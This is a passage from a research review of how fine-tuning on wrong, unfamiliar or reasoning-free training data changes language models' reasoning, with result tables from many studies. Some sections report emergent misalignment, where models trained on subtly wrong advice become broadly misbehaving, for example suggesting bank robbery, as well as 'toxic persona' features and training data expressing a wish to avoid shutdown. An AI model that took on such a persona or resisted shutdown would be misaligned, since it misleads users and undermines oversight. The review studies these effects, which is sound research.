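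Wrong attempts also helped almost as much as right ones when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions and tested it on mathematics. Its average in mathematics rose from 19.1% to 44.6% with right attempts and to 43.7% with wrong ones. With a different teacher (the model that writes the solutions), Gemma3-12B, it scored 38.5% in mathematics after training on right attempts and 38.4% after training on wrong ones.

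The largest gap among these extra tests came from long traces that Qwen3-4B wrote with its thinking mode on. Fine-tuning on the correct traces led to a score of 46.5%, compared with 44.4% for the wrong ones.

Training Qwen3-4B-Base only on wrong solutions made it better at solving the training problems, rather than teaching it to repeat the wrong answers. It solved about 13% of those problems before training and 34.6% afterwards, compared with 36.4% after training on right solutions. As with the puzzle labels, when the failed attempts end in different answers, training reinforces no single wrong answer much, but it strongly reinforces the sound steps the attempts share.

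Some of the improvement outside mathematics may come from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored only 16.2% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Both kinds of training would fix this equally well, which could hide a difference in how they affect reasoning.

The wrong set probably contains harder problems, which could hide a difference as well if they make better training data.

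A second experiment in the paper suggests that the mistaken tokens did little harm. The researchers repeated the training with a loss of $-p$ per token instead of $-\log p$. This multiplies the push on each token by $p$, so training largely ignores surprising tokens. In the sugar example, the mistaken 3 would get about 2% of the total push instead of a quarter. If such tokens had been doing much damage, the gap between right and wrong attempts should have shrunk noticeably, but in mathematics it only fell from 1.0 points to 0.8.

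The fewer right attempts there were, the more it helped to add wrong ones. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% in mathematics after training on 512 right attempts, and 26.4% when the researchers added five times as many wrong ones. But the model also got six times as much training on the larger set, because the number of passes stayed the same, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the content of the wrong attempts.

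The paper limits its conclusion to small, local mistakes. A competent teacher wrote the solutions, and many of them were nearly correct. In one, the model starts a product at the second term instead of the first and then cancels the remaining terms correctly, which gives 503/2 instead of 502.

### Failed attempts that beat successful ones

Tian and colleagues found that training on wrong-answer traces often led to better results on unfamiliar subjects than training on right-answer ones. They had Qwen3-8B write reasoning traces for mathematics problems and for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then trained five models for 20 passes on equal numbers of right and wrong traces.

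The table shows accuracy before training, after training on right traces, and after training on wrong traces. General reasoning is the average of MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and BBH (a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks).

| Model | Trained on mathematics, tested on general reasoning | Trained on MMLU, tested on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.1 / 41.5 / 52.4 | 32.2 / 35.4 / 38.4 |
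| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.5 / 51.4 / 66.2 | 41.0 / 50.4 / 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.2 / 65.9 / 75.8 | 39.3 / 61.5 / 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.6 / 71.3 / 81.2 | 39.7 / 65.8 / 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.1 / 36.7 / 51.1 | 1.1 / 9.7 / 14.0 |

Training on wrong mathematics traces led to general reasoning scores an average of 12 points higher than training on right ones. With MMLU traces, the average advantage in mathematics was only 2 points, and two of the five models scored slightly lower after training on wrong traces. One of the four mathematics tests has only 40 problems, and each model attempted each problem once. Without that test, all five models score higher in mathematics after training on wrong traces, by 1.8 points on average.

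Tian and colleagues attribute the advantage to the variety of errors in the failed traces. They used Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro model to sort the traces into 9 types of error with, by their main count, 22 recurring patterns. These include misunderstanding the problem, misremembering a theorem, starting from a false premise, mixing up units and missing a boundary case. They argue that a model trained on many kinds of failure has to learn the reasoning those failures share, whereas successful solutions resemble each other and encourage shortcuts.

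But most of the mathematics traces marked wrong may have been correct. Gemini attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 (71%) either to an incorrect reference answer or to the scoring program misreading a correct answer. For MMLU, the share was 23%.

If Gemini's judgments were correct, the 12-point advantage came from a dataset in which only about 1,060 traces contained a real error, and the 2-point advantage came from one with about 6,670. In that case, the dataset that better tests the effect of wrong answers produced the much smaller advantage. Gemini may have been too ready to classify the answer key as wrong when a trace looked convincing, but even then the label "wrong" would be doubtful for a large part of the mathematics data.

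The two sets may also have contained different problems, since the researchers made them the same size but apparently didn't match them problem by problem. Problems whose answers are hard for a program to read would tend to end up in the wrong-answer set. Their answers may take more varied forms, which could leave a model better able to answer multiple-choice questions after training on mathematics.

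Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU fell from 66.5% to 42.0% after training on correct mathematics traces, but only to 62.1% after training on wrong ones. Correct solutions seem unlikely to have destroyed that much general knowledge, so the model may simply have become worse at choosing a lettered option.

Whatever its cause, the gap persisted, unlike the temporary dip that Ren and colleagues found. After 5, 10, 15 and 20 passes through the mathematics data, Qwen2.5-7B scored at least 13 points higher on MMLU-Pro when trained on wrong traces than when trained on right ones. In mathematics itself, wrong traces were slower to help. After five passes, the model trained on them scored more than five points lower on two of the tests. By the end, it scored higher on one of these and lower on the other.

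Wrong answers did some harm in the subject they came from. The four Qwen models scored 2 to 5 points lower on general reasoning after training on wrong MMLU traces than after training on right ones. Llama again scored higher with the wrong traces.

Tian and colleagues also developed a training method that gives extra weight to examples whose loss has fallen least since the previous pass. With a mixture of right and wrong traces, the most heavily weighted example was usually a wrong one, especially early in training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 67.3% on general reasoning with this method, compared with 65.6% with ordinary training on the same mixture. This suggests that the wrong traces weren't harmful, since giving harmful traces extra weight should have lowered the score. However, the method also emphasises difficult right traces, which may explain part of the gain.

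### When filtering helps

Developers who prepare reasoning data often discard every solution with a wrong answer. In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that keeping these solutions interfered with learning when the problems were easy, but did no apparent harm when the problems were hard, and may even have helped. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on solutions by DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger reasoning model. Since most of their problems were hard, they kept all the solutions for their final training set of 1.5 million examples.

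This makes sense because filtering out wrong answers can remove more useful data on hard problems than on easy ones. On an easy problem, a strong teacher produces plenty of right solutions, so the student loses almost nothing when a wrong one is discarded. The wrong one may also contain a basic blunder. On a hard problem, the teacher may fail most of the time, and discarding its failures can remove the problem from the data altogether. The student would then see fewer examples of sustained work on difficult questions.

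*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make reasoning models write shorter traces, also compared filtered and unfiltered data. But the unfiltered set was more than twice as large, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of wrong answers. Any advantage of the unfiltered set could come from the extra examples.

### Where wrong answers still hurt

Countdown shows the harm from natural errors most clearly. All three models scored 16 to 20 points lower when fine-tuned on wrong attempts than when fine-tuned on right ones, although they still scored higher than the untuned models.

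In one Countdown problem, the solver has to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. A successful attempt computes 86 − 50 = 36, then 36 + 63 = 99, then 99 − 42 = 57. The failed attempt gets as far as 63 − 6 = 57 but has no way to make the 6, and ends with an expression worth 31. Its arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show a successful search, which is the whole skill the puzzle requires. In the sugar problem, by contrast, the failed attempt shows nearly everything a student needs to learn.

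Harm may also appear only later. Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards it for right answers. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data* (2026), training on varied approaches that ended in wrong answers left later reinforcement learning below its baseline. A model might therefore look unharmed after fine-tuning and still be a worse starting point for the next stage. (Starting from deliberately corrupted traces is a separate case.)

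The results from Tian and colleagues don't contradict this. They also applied reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, and their weighted method gave a better starting point than ordinary training. But both models they compared had trained on a mixture of right and wrong traces. Without a model trained only on right traces, the experiment can't show whether the wrong ones helped or hindered the reinforcement learning.

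Reasoning traces that end in right answers can also be poor training data. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought* (2026), the model that wrote the traces had already seen the correct answer, and its traces were worse for training even though they ended correctly. This may be because a model that knows the answer can justify it without showing how to find it. The result complicates the case against wrong answers, because a dataset whose final answers are all correct can still teach worse reasoning than a failed attempt made without seeing the answer.

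### What could reconcile these results

The effect depends heavily on what the model could do before training. The experiments with the largest gains used models that didn't already write long reasoning traces, and almost any competent worked solution could teach them to do so. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Qwen3-8B-Base improved about as much from training on problems it could already solve at least seven times out of eight as from a random selection of problems. It evidently had more to learn about how to work through a problem than about the answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was already good at mathematics, gained almost nothing from training on either right or wrong attempts at MATH problems.

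A model that already reasons at length can gain less from these traces and be harmed more by them. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned four reasoning models on the same 1,000 traces, which they describe as high-quality. The average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on five mathematics tests rose from 51.6% to 57.2%, and two smaller models from the same family also improved. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 59.3% to 51.4%, so a similar drop after training on wrong-answer traces would not by itself show that the wrong answers caused it. None of the three main studies of wrong-answer traces started from a reasoning model, so their reassuring results may not apply to such models.

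Which model wrote the traces can matter as much as whether they are correct. Gemma-2-2B reached 15% on MATH after training on its own wrong attempts and 19% after training on its own right ones. When it trained on attempts by the much larger Gemma-2-27B-IT, it reached 19% with wrong attempts and 23% with right ones, so the larger model's wrong attempts were as useful for training as the smaller model's right ones.

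Differences between datasets can be even larger. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 22.8% in mathematics after training on short solutions from NuminaMath, which also gave poor results in Ren and colleagues' experiments, and 43.2% after training on wrong attempts by Qwen3-4B. The training runs differed in length, but that could hardly explain a gap of 20 points when training on right and wrong attempts by the same teacher gave scores less than half a point apart.

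The place and kind of error also matter. A slip in the last line leaves most of a solution correct, and misreading a scale at the start can make the numbers wrong but leave the method sound. An unsuccessful search omits the step the student model needs, and an invented formula makes the method itself wrong. Studies that sort solutions only by their final answers group all these errors together. The mix of errors will depend on the teacher model and the problems, so wrong-answer traces may have no single effect.

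Finally, the choice of baseline matters here as it did with label noise. Gemma-2-2B averaged 18.3% on MATH over five runs with wrong attempts:

| Compared with | Score | Apparent effect of wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The untuned model, no solved examples | 12% | +6 points |
| The untuned model, four solved examples | 17% | +1 point |
| Training on human solutions | 16.2% | +2 points |
| Training on right attempts by the same teacher | 22.3% | −4 points |

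Only the last of these comes close to a matched control.

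## Why would a model reason worse after such training?

A model's reasoning could get worse for at least four reasons. The model might stop writing out its reasoning, or write it in a style that it handles badly. It might have learned to act like someone who gives bad answers. Or the training might have damaged its weights, making everything it does a little worse. Only the third explanation requires the training answers to be wrong. The evidence for it is strong for advice and factual questions but much weaker for reasoning.

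### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a fine-tuned model attempts a mathematics problem unrelated to its training. The four explanations lead us to expect different failures:

| Explanation | Likely response | Would right answers in the same format do the same harm? | Where scores should fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped reasoning | Short, often with an empty or missing reasoning block | Yes, at least at first | Problems that need written steps |
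| Unfamiliar style | Full steps in another author's manner, with more mistakes | Yes, if the same author wrote them | Problems that need many written steps |
| Bad-answer role | Fluent steps to a wrong answer, although the model could find the right one | No | Any question, even one that needs no steps |
| General damage | Mistakes of every kind | Partly, depending on how far the training text contradicts the model's own predictions | Every kind of test, whatever the prompt |

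More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. For example, training on bare answers makes a model less likely to open its reasoning block, but if that were the only problem, forcing the block open should restore the model's accuracy. Mendi and Bent tried this with a model they had trained on one-token decisions. They prompted it to reason and also started the reasoning for it, but its decisions got even worse. So either the model's reasoning had deteriorated too, or the model no longer used its reasoning well.

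### Training on another model's ordinary answers

In May 2026, researchers tested several of these predictions without deliberately wrong answers. They had a teacher model respond to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and questions. They then trained an adapter for a different model, the student, on these responses, without selecting them for being right or wrong. The students included Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and three sizes of Qwen3. The teachers ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

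Each student then attempted 200 problems from each of four tests. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly fell little, if at all. On MATH-500 and a set of Olympiad problems, the drop ranged from small to large, depending on the pair of models. MMLU needs only one token, the letter of the answer, while the mathematics problems generally need a long chain of thought. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder problems. Removing the mathematics problems from Alpaca made no difference, so the students weren't simply copying bad solutions.

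This looks like a problem with reasoning in particular, but slight damage to everything could produce the same pattern. Suppose a solution takes $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, so it solves the problem with probability $q^n$. If training lowers $q$ from 0.99 to 0.97 on every kind of problem, we get:

| Steps needed | Solved before training | Solved after training |
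|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 40 | 67% | 30% |

A test with 200 one-step questions would hardly detect a two-point loss, so the researchers needed other ways to tell the explanations apart.

Copying weak teachers may have made the students reason worse, but it can't be the full explanation, because the Qwen models got worse even when Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 had written the responses. The researchers also fitted a line relating each student's loss to the gap in ability between student and teacher, and it predicts a loss unless the teacher outscores the student by at least about 13 points. Teacher quality does seem to matter a little, but much of the relationship came from the Llama models, which were bad at mathematics and tended to make poor teachers. Without them, the correlation was only 0.389.

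The perplexity of the teacher's responses, a measure of how hard they were for the student to predict, was only weakly related to the harm they did. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that hard-to-predict text changes the student's weights erratically. The researchers also trained students to continue lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher. These lists were harder for the students to predict than the chat responses, yet training on them did much less harm. This fits the idea that the harm comes from imitating an unfamiliar style, since a list of numbers contains no sentences or steps to imitate.

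To test for general damage, the researchers labelled each training prompt "mode A" if the response was the student's own and "mode B" if it was the teacher's. After training, the students did worse at mathematics in mode B but not in mode A. General damage to the weights should have made them worse in both modes.

I don't think this rules out general damage, because half of the training rewarded the student for responding in mode A as it always had. This could have repaired some damage in that mode as it arose. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the Qwen models still got worse only in mode B, but Llama-70B got worse in both modes.

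The researchers then started each response with some text that the student had written before training. This helped a Qwen model that had been trained on Llama's responses. The text might have helped by giving away part of the solution, so the researchers also gave it to Llama models, which improved much more slowly. It therefore seems to have helped Qwen by returning it to the way it worked before training.

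Two Qwen3 reasoning models were trained on a teacher's responses with reasoning switched off, then tested with it switched on. They lost less ability than models without a separate reasoning trace. The training had not taught them to write their traces in the teacher's style, so the traces presumably stayed closer to normal.

This seems to conflict with the results from Twist and colleagues, in which Qwen3-8B lost much of its reasoning after training with empty blocks. The training loss may explain the difference. If the prompt already contains the empty block, the loss doesn't train the model to produce one.

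The damaged models could still solve some of the problems they now usually failed. When the researchers allowed up to 64 attempts at each Olympiad problem, the gap between the original Qwen model and one trained on Llama's responses narrowed but didn't close. Briefly training the damaged models on their own earlier responses also restored most of the lost accuracy in many cases, which would be unlikely if the weights were permanently damaged.

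### What makes a style unfamiliar?

The researchers concluded that the unfamiliar style caused most of the harm, though they acknowledged that each piece of evidence was weak by itself. One of their results shows that "style" must mean more than tone of voice. They asked models to respond like pirates, then trained each model on its own responses so that it would talk this way without being asked. Scores hardly fell, except on IFEval, which penalises some features of pirate talk. Pirate talk is surely unfamiliar, but because each model had written its own training responses, it may have kept its usual way of breaking up a problem and checking the steps.

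de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried to vary the author while keeping the content the same. They started with responses by GPT-4.1 that expressed either concern for animals or a wish to avoid being shut down. GPT-4.1 rewrote one copy of these responses to bring out the reasoning, and Qwen3.5-4B rewrote another. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version. It kept more of its accuracy on GPQA when it trained on its own rewrites.

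However, Qwen's own rewrites also taught it less concern for animals and less resistance to shutdown than the other version did. So the two versions can't have been equivalent, and the rewrites might have preserved Qwen's ability partly because they changed the model less overall.

Training on another model's rewrites doesn't always cause harm. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model from another family, also lowered Qwen3.5-4B's GPQA score, but rewrites by the larger Qwen3.6-27B preserved it about as well as Qwen3.5-4B's own rewrites did. The effect may depend on how closely the text resembles what Qwen3.5-4B would have written itself.

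*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports that reasoning models also became much worse at writing code after extensive fine-tuning. The researchers first blamed poor responses from the teacher model, easy prompts and leaked test questions, but eventually traced most of the decline to training on text that the student model hadn't written.

If style is the main problem, training on a teacher's right and wrong attempts should have similar effects, whether good or bad, because both are written in the teacher's style. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* found roughly this. It would also explain why high-quality traces made Qwen3-4B-Thinking worse at mathematics in the experiments by Fan and colleagues, since that model already had a well-practised way of reasoning that the new style could displace.

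An unfamiliar style also complicates studies of deliberately wrong answers. If another model wrote the wrong answers, that model must also write the correct answers used as a control. Otherwise, the effect of the style can't be separated from the effect of the errors.

### Learning to play a bad adviser

Wrong answers could also do harm by teaching a model what kind of writer to imitate. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct response, an obviously incorrect one and a subtly incorrect one.

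They then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set. Every set of incorrect responses led to misbehaviour on unrelated questions, and none of the correct sets did. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This second network breaks the model's internal activity into features, about 2.1 million in this case, only a few of which are active at once. They picked out the 1,000 features that had become more active after training on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

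Ten features had a particularly strong effect. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the others were active on sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on. Strengthening an unreliable character makes all the wrong answers in a dataset more likely at once, which lowers the training loss. But it also strengthens the character's other habits, which have nothing to do with the dataset.

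This could also explain why wrong answers with full working usually do less harm than we might fear. Suppose a careful writer gets 95% of lines right and an unreliable one gets 50% right. A wrong line is then ten times as likely to come from the unreliable writer, while a right line is only about half as likely to. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the kind of example matters:

| Training example | How far one example favours the unreliable writer | After three examples |
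|---|---|---|
| Bare wrong answer | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Three sound lines, then a mistake | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| Four lines of nonsense | 10,000 times | A trillion times |

If the unreliable writer starts out a thousand times less likely than the careful one, three wrong answers given without reasoning make the two equally likely. Three solutions like the failed one to the sugar problem barely change the odds, because the correct steps in each solution mostly offset the evidence from its mistake. Fine-tuning responds to the same evidence, though it doesn't carry out this exact calculation.

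Natural human errors don't seem to create the same role. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,039 low-quality, human-written answers to mathematics questions, and on other human data. Some of these models started to misbehave after 5 to 10 training steps, but they also became incoherent. The versions that remained coherent misbehaved in less than 1% of responses. The toxic persona feature was barely active, and good human data had nearly the same effect as bad.

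When GPT-4o minimally edited the human responses before training, the fine-tuned models were more coherent and misbehaved less. This looks much more like an effect of training on an unfamiliar style than of the model taking on the role of someone who gives bad answers.

### Does the role include bad reasoning?

A model that plays a bad adviser is not necessarily bad at mathematics. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make its statements less accurate. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire, however, caused factual errors. Obvious errors in the training data tended to activate the sarcasm features, while subtle ones activated a feature for understatement. So the model may take on several roles, and only some of them may affect whether its answers are true.

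The role can appear in a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. Its reasoning then sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or one called "AntiGPT", so a reasoning model can treat bad answers as part of a character, although this training differed from supervised fine-tuning.

Domingues and colleagues used six of the OpenAI sets of incorrect answers in their benchmark, and training on these lowered GSM8K scores only slightly. If the models had generally adopted the role of someone who gets things wrong, they should have failed far more of the problems. The much larger rise in false answers to factual questions fits that role better. Perhaps the models adopted the narrower role of a bad adviser, who gives bad advice and repeats myths but still does arithmetic correctly.

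Small details of the training responses can also affect how far a habit spreads. After de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions that put the final answer in a box, it boxed its answers to only 10.3% of questions on other subjects. When each training response also stated that the model always boxes its answers, this rose to 94.5%. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead, which said that the question was one of a larger set, raised it to 62.5%, and they could not explain why. The effects of two datasets with equally wrong answers might therefore spread very differently.

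### Wrong answers that the model can recognise

The bad-answer role should be strongest when the model can tell that the training answers are wrong. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested this with solutions the models had written themselves, so training on an unfamiliar author's writing can't explain much of the result.

The researchers told Qwen3.6-27B to write incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems, then to rewrite each solution three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated how wrong each solution was, and the researchers sorted the solutions into five levels. They did the same with questions about trivia, cooking and sports, and trained a control model on correct answers in each subject.

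The correct answer to one problem is 108, which is 90% of half of 240. In examples from a smaller Qwen model, a solution at the lowest level has correct working but gives 110 as the answer. One at the middle level triples 240 instead of halving it, miscalculates the result as 360 and answers 324. One at the highest level changes 90% to 10% and the maximum to 480, then halves 480 to get 240.

Misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest mathematics errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The model's solutions to new mathematics problems also became about as wrong as the ones it had trained on.

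Yet when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues showed the model the true answer alongside one answer from each of the five levels and measured the probability it gave each option, it still favoured the true answer. This is good evidence that the model had learned to write bad solutions without losing everything it knew about the problems. However, recognising an answer among six options is easier than working it out, so we can't conclude that the model's ability to reason was intact.

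The researchers also used a probe to estimate whether the model represented an answer as true. After training, the probe was less accurate at separating true answers from wrong ones of the kind the model had trained on. Some of the falsehoods may therefore have changed what the model represents as true, as well as what it writes.

The tests of general ability showed little harm:

| Training | MMLU | IFEval |
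|---|---|---|
| Wrong mathematics, at five levels | Little change | Little change |
| Wrong trivia | Down to 68.9% at some levels, a modest loss | Little change |
| Wrong cooking answers | Little change | Some loss |
| A single false fact, on two facts | Within about 1 point of the untuned model | About 5 to 8 points below a control trained on the true fact |

The losses in the first three rows didn't increase as the answers became more wrong, although misalignment did. This counts against the idea that more severe errors do more damage to the weights.

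But scores on MMLU and IFEval also mostly held steady in the experiments with ordinary chat responses, while scores on long mathematics problems fell. Stable scores on these tests therefore don't show that the models kept their ability to reason. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues leave models with a chain of thought to future work.

The researchers also taught the model twelve false facts, such as that Britain voted to stay in the European Union. One set of training responses only asserted the false fact, while another described a world in which it was true. For 11 of the 12 facts, the model trained on the descriptions misbehaved less, even though both models stated the same falsehood. Training on the descriptions had generally made the model represent the fact as true. A writer who believes a false fact is mistaken rather than dishonest, so training on that writer's text is less likely to make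 the model adopt a dishonest role.

Ordinary errors in training data should do little to teach a model to play the role of someone who gives bad answers if the model itself finds those errors convincing. Deliberately absurd answers should have a much larger effect, even in small numbers.

### General damage to the weights

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, make a more specific case for damage. They argue that the worst training tokens are those where the model confidently expects something else. Confidence depends on how the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens, which they measure with the entropy

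$$H = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$$

where $P(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Suppose the training token has a probability of 0.01. If a single rival has the other 0.99, the entropy is only 0.06, so the model is very sure of itself. If 99 rivals have 0.01 each, the entropy is 4.6 and the model has no clear preference. Both cases have the same loss, 4.6, but the training does different things. In the first it has to overturn one strong expectation, while in the second it only has to raise one option among many.

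The distinction helps explain why the number lists did so little harm. Although a student can't predict the next number in someone else's list, it has no strong expectation for the training to overturn.

Diao and colleagues trained three models on about 19,000 correct mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-235B. The models' average mathematics scores rose by 1 to 23 points, but their scores on most of the other tests fell.

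| Model | MMLU, before and after | IFEval, before and after | CLUEWSC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 77.1 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 79.5 | 85.2 / 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 84.1 / 76.9 | 78.3 / 74.2 | 91.9 / 93.8 |
| GLM4-9B | 70.2 / 57.3 | 74.4 / 69.8 | 85.1 / 84.8 |

Qwen3-4B lost almost 11 points on CLUEWSC and hardly any on MMLU, while the other two models showed the reverse pattern. If the training damaged the weights, the damage was uneven.

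Diao and colleagues then excluded from the loss the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. This almost eliminated the drop in general ability, and they conclude that these confident conflicts caused the drop. But it also made the model learn less mathematics, so part of the benefit may have come from weaker training. The unfamiliar-style explanation would also account for the benefit, because many confident conflicts would occur where the teacher's style differs from the student's, and removing those tokens would let the student keep its own style.

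*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* compares fine-tuning on other models' text with training on a model's own attempts. Fine-tuning on other models' text changed the model's internal representations and outputs much more, and the resulting abilities transferred less well to other subjects. Here too, the changes could be the damage itself or just the effects of learning a new style.

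Training on right answers can also conflict with a model's confident predictions. A reasoning model strongly predicts that its response will open with a reasoning block, so an answer without reasoning contradicts that prediction whether it is right or wrong. The model's own natural mistakes should conflict less, because they are often tokens to which it already assigned fairly high probability.

### Which explanation fits which kind of data?

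The best-supported explanation differs between the four kinds of training example:

| | Answer only | With working |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Skipped reasoning, with some further loss in certain models | Unfamiliar style or general damage, in models that already reason well |
| Wrong answer | Skipped reasoning, probably with a bad-answer role if the errors are blatant | For natural slips, the same as for right answers. For nonsense, a bad-answer role or a badly learned method |

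When a model is fine-tuned on right answers without working, its shorter responses and missing traces can be explained by it skipping the reasoning. This doesn't explain why Llama-R1-8B got worse at GSM8K even when it kept its traces. That loss could come from writing in an unfamiliar style or from general damage to the weights. Starting the model's responses with text it wrote before fine-tuning would help to decide between the two, since this should restore a lost style but wouldn't repair damaged weights.

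The same uncertainty applies to training on right answers with working. I lean towards style as the explanation for the losses on long mathematics problems, because changing the author had such a large effect and a little of the model's own text helped so much. General damage is at least as plausible for the losses Diao and colleagues found on MMLU, which may involve little or no written reasoning.

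In most experiments so far, training on a teacher's natural wrong-answer traces had similar effects to training on its right answers, so the effects of the wrong ones need no separate explanation. The main exception is Countdown, where the failed attempts simply gave the student less to learn from.

The effect of training on nonsense is harder to interpret. Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH may have fallen to 8% because the model had adopted the role of a bad solver, or because it had learned to use invented formulas. A model playing a bad solver should still recognise the correct answer when offered a choice, as Qwen3.6-27B did. It should also make more mistakes in logic or science, where the invented formulas don't apply.

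Training on wrong answers without any reasoning is the kind most likely to make a model both lose the habit of reasoning and adopt the role of someone who gives bad answers. A tester could partly separate these causes by starting the reasoning block for both the model and its matched control. If the model has only lost the habit, it should then do as well as the control. If it has also adopted the role, it should write a fluent trace that leads to a wrong answer.

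## Can the lost reasoning be restored or the loss prevented?

A few training updates can restore most of the reasoning that a model lost in fine-tuning, at least when the training data was correct but contained no reasoning. Some methods that take little effort can also prevent much of the loss. But only one of the main experiments on these remedies used wrong solutions, and it tested a small model on the same kind of problem the model was trained on.

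### Why fast recovery is evidence

The speed of recovery during retraining can help show whether fine-tuning erased an ability or only suppressed it. Suppose a model's score in mathematics falls from 95% to 22% after fine-tuning. A few examples might be enough to restore the score if the model still has the ability but no longer uses it, whereas relearning a lost ability should take about as much training as learning it did. This test works only if the retraining doesn't itself teach much mathematics.

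Many models that lost accuracy after training on another model's chat responses had already regained most of it through brief training on their own earlier responses. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) then measured how the recovery proceeds from one update to the next.

The experiment started with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which solved 94.7% of 221 competition problems when Sheikh opened its reasoning block. One copy, the "drilled" one, was trained about eight times on each of 579 of the model's own correct solutions to other problems. A second, the "once-trained" one, was trained once on each of 4,480 solutions. Both copies still solved about 95% of the test problems.

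Both copies then went through a second stage of training that didn't teach them to solve such problems. The table shows their accuracy afterwards, in percent, with the reasoning block opened for them. The last two columns show results from 20 updates at three times the earlier learning rate.

| | Before the second stage | One pass through everyday instructions | 20 strong updates on instructions | 20 strong updates on bare answers |
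|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |

Training on the same bare answers ruined the drilled copy's reasoning but did no measurable harm to the other copy. A third copy, which had trained on the drilled copy's 579 problems just as often but with a different correct solution each time, was also unharmed. So the repeated texts, not the small number of problems, made the reasoning fragile. Sheikh does not establish how repetition does this. Differences in earlier training might also help explain why the same chemistry data affected Nemotron-7B and Olmo-3-7B so differently, though this is speculation.

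### From opening the block to retraining

The simplest remedy is to open the reasoning block for the model. After the strong updates on instructions, none of the models that Sheikh checked opened a block on its own, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. With the block opened, the once-trained copy recovered to 94.7%, so it had lost only the tendency to start reasoning, but the drilled copy reached only 59.3%. An ordinary test would have missed most of this difference, because the two copies scored less than 10 points apart without the opened block.

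After training on bare answers, the drilled copy gave up early even inside an open block. Its median response was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for the once-trained copy. Sheikh tried to make it continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever it stopped too soon or without a final answer, up to eight times per response. This regained only 6.5% of the extra loss, which is the accuracy the drilled copy lost beyond what the once-trained copy lost. The continued responses had a median length of 6,688 tokens but seldom reached the right answer. (After the strong updates on instructions, the same method regained 41%.)

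This looked like a lost ability until Sheikh retrained the drilled copy on the original model's correct solutions to new problems, with 32 solutions per update. The share of the gap recovered after $k$ updates is

$$R_k = \frac{a_k-a_0}{a_{\text{ref}}-a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the damaged copy's accuracy, $a_k$ is its accuracy after $k$ updates and $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy of the once-trained copy after the same second stage. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means the gap has closed. For the copy damaged by bare answers, $a_{\text{ref}}$ is 94.8%:

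| Updates | Accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 92.8% | 0.97 |
| 20 | 93.3% | 0.98 |

Five updates use only 160 solutions, but these were mathematics solutions and could have taught the model some mathematics. Sheikh therefore retrained the damaged copy on 640 chat responses in which the original model had reasoned before answering. Probably fewer than ten of these were responses to mathematics problems, yet 20 updates brought accuracy back to 92.3%. The model is unlikely to have learned competition mathematics from this data, so the ability must have survived.

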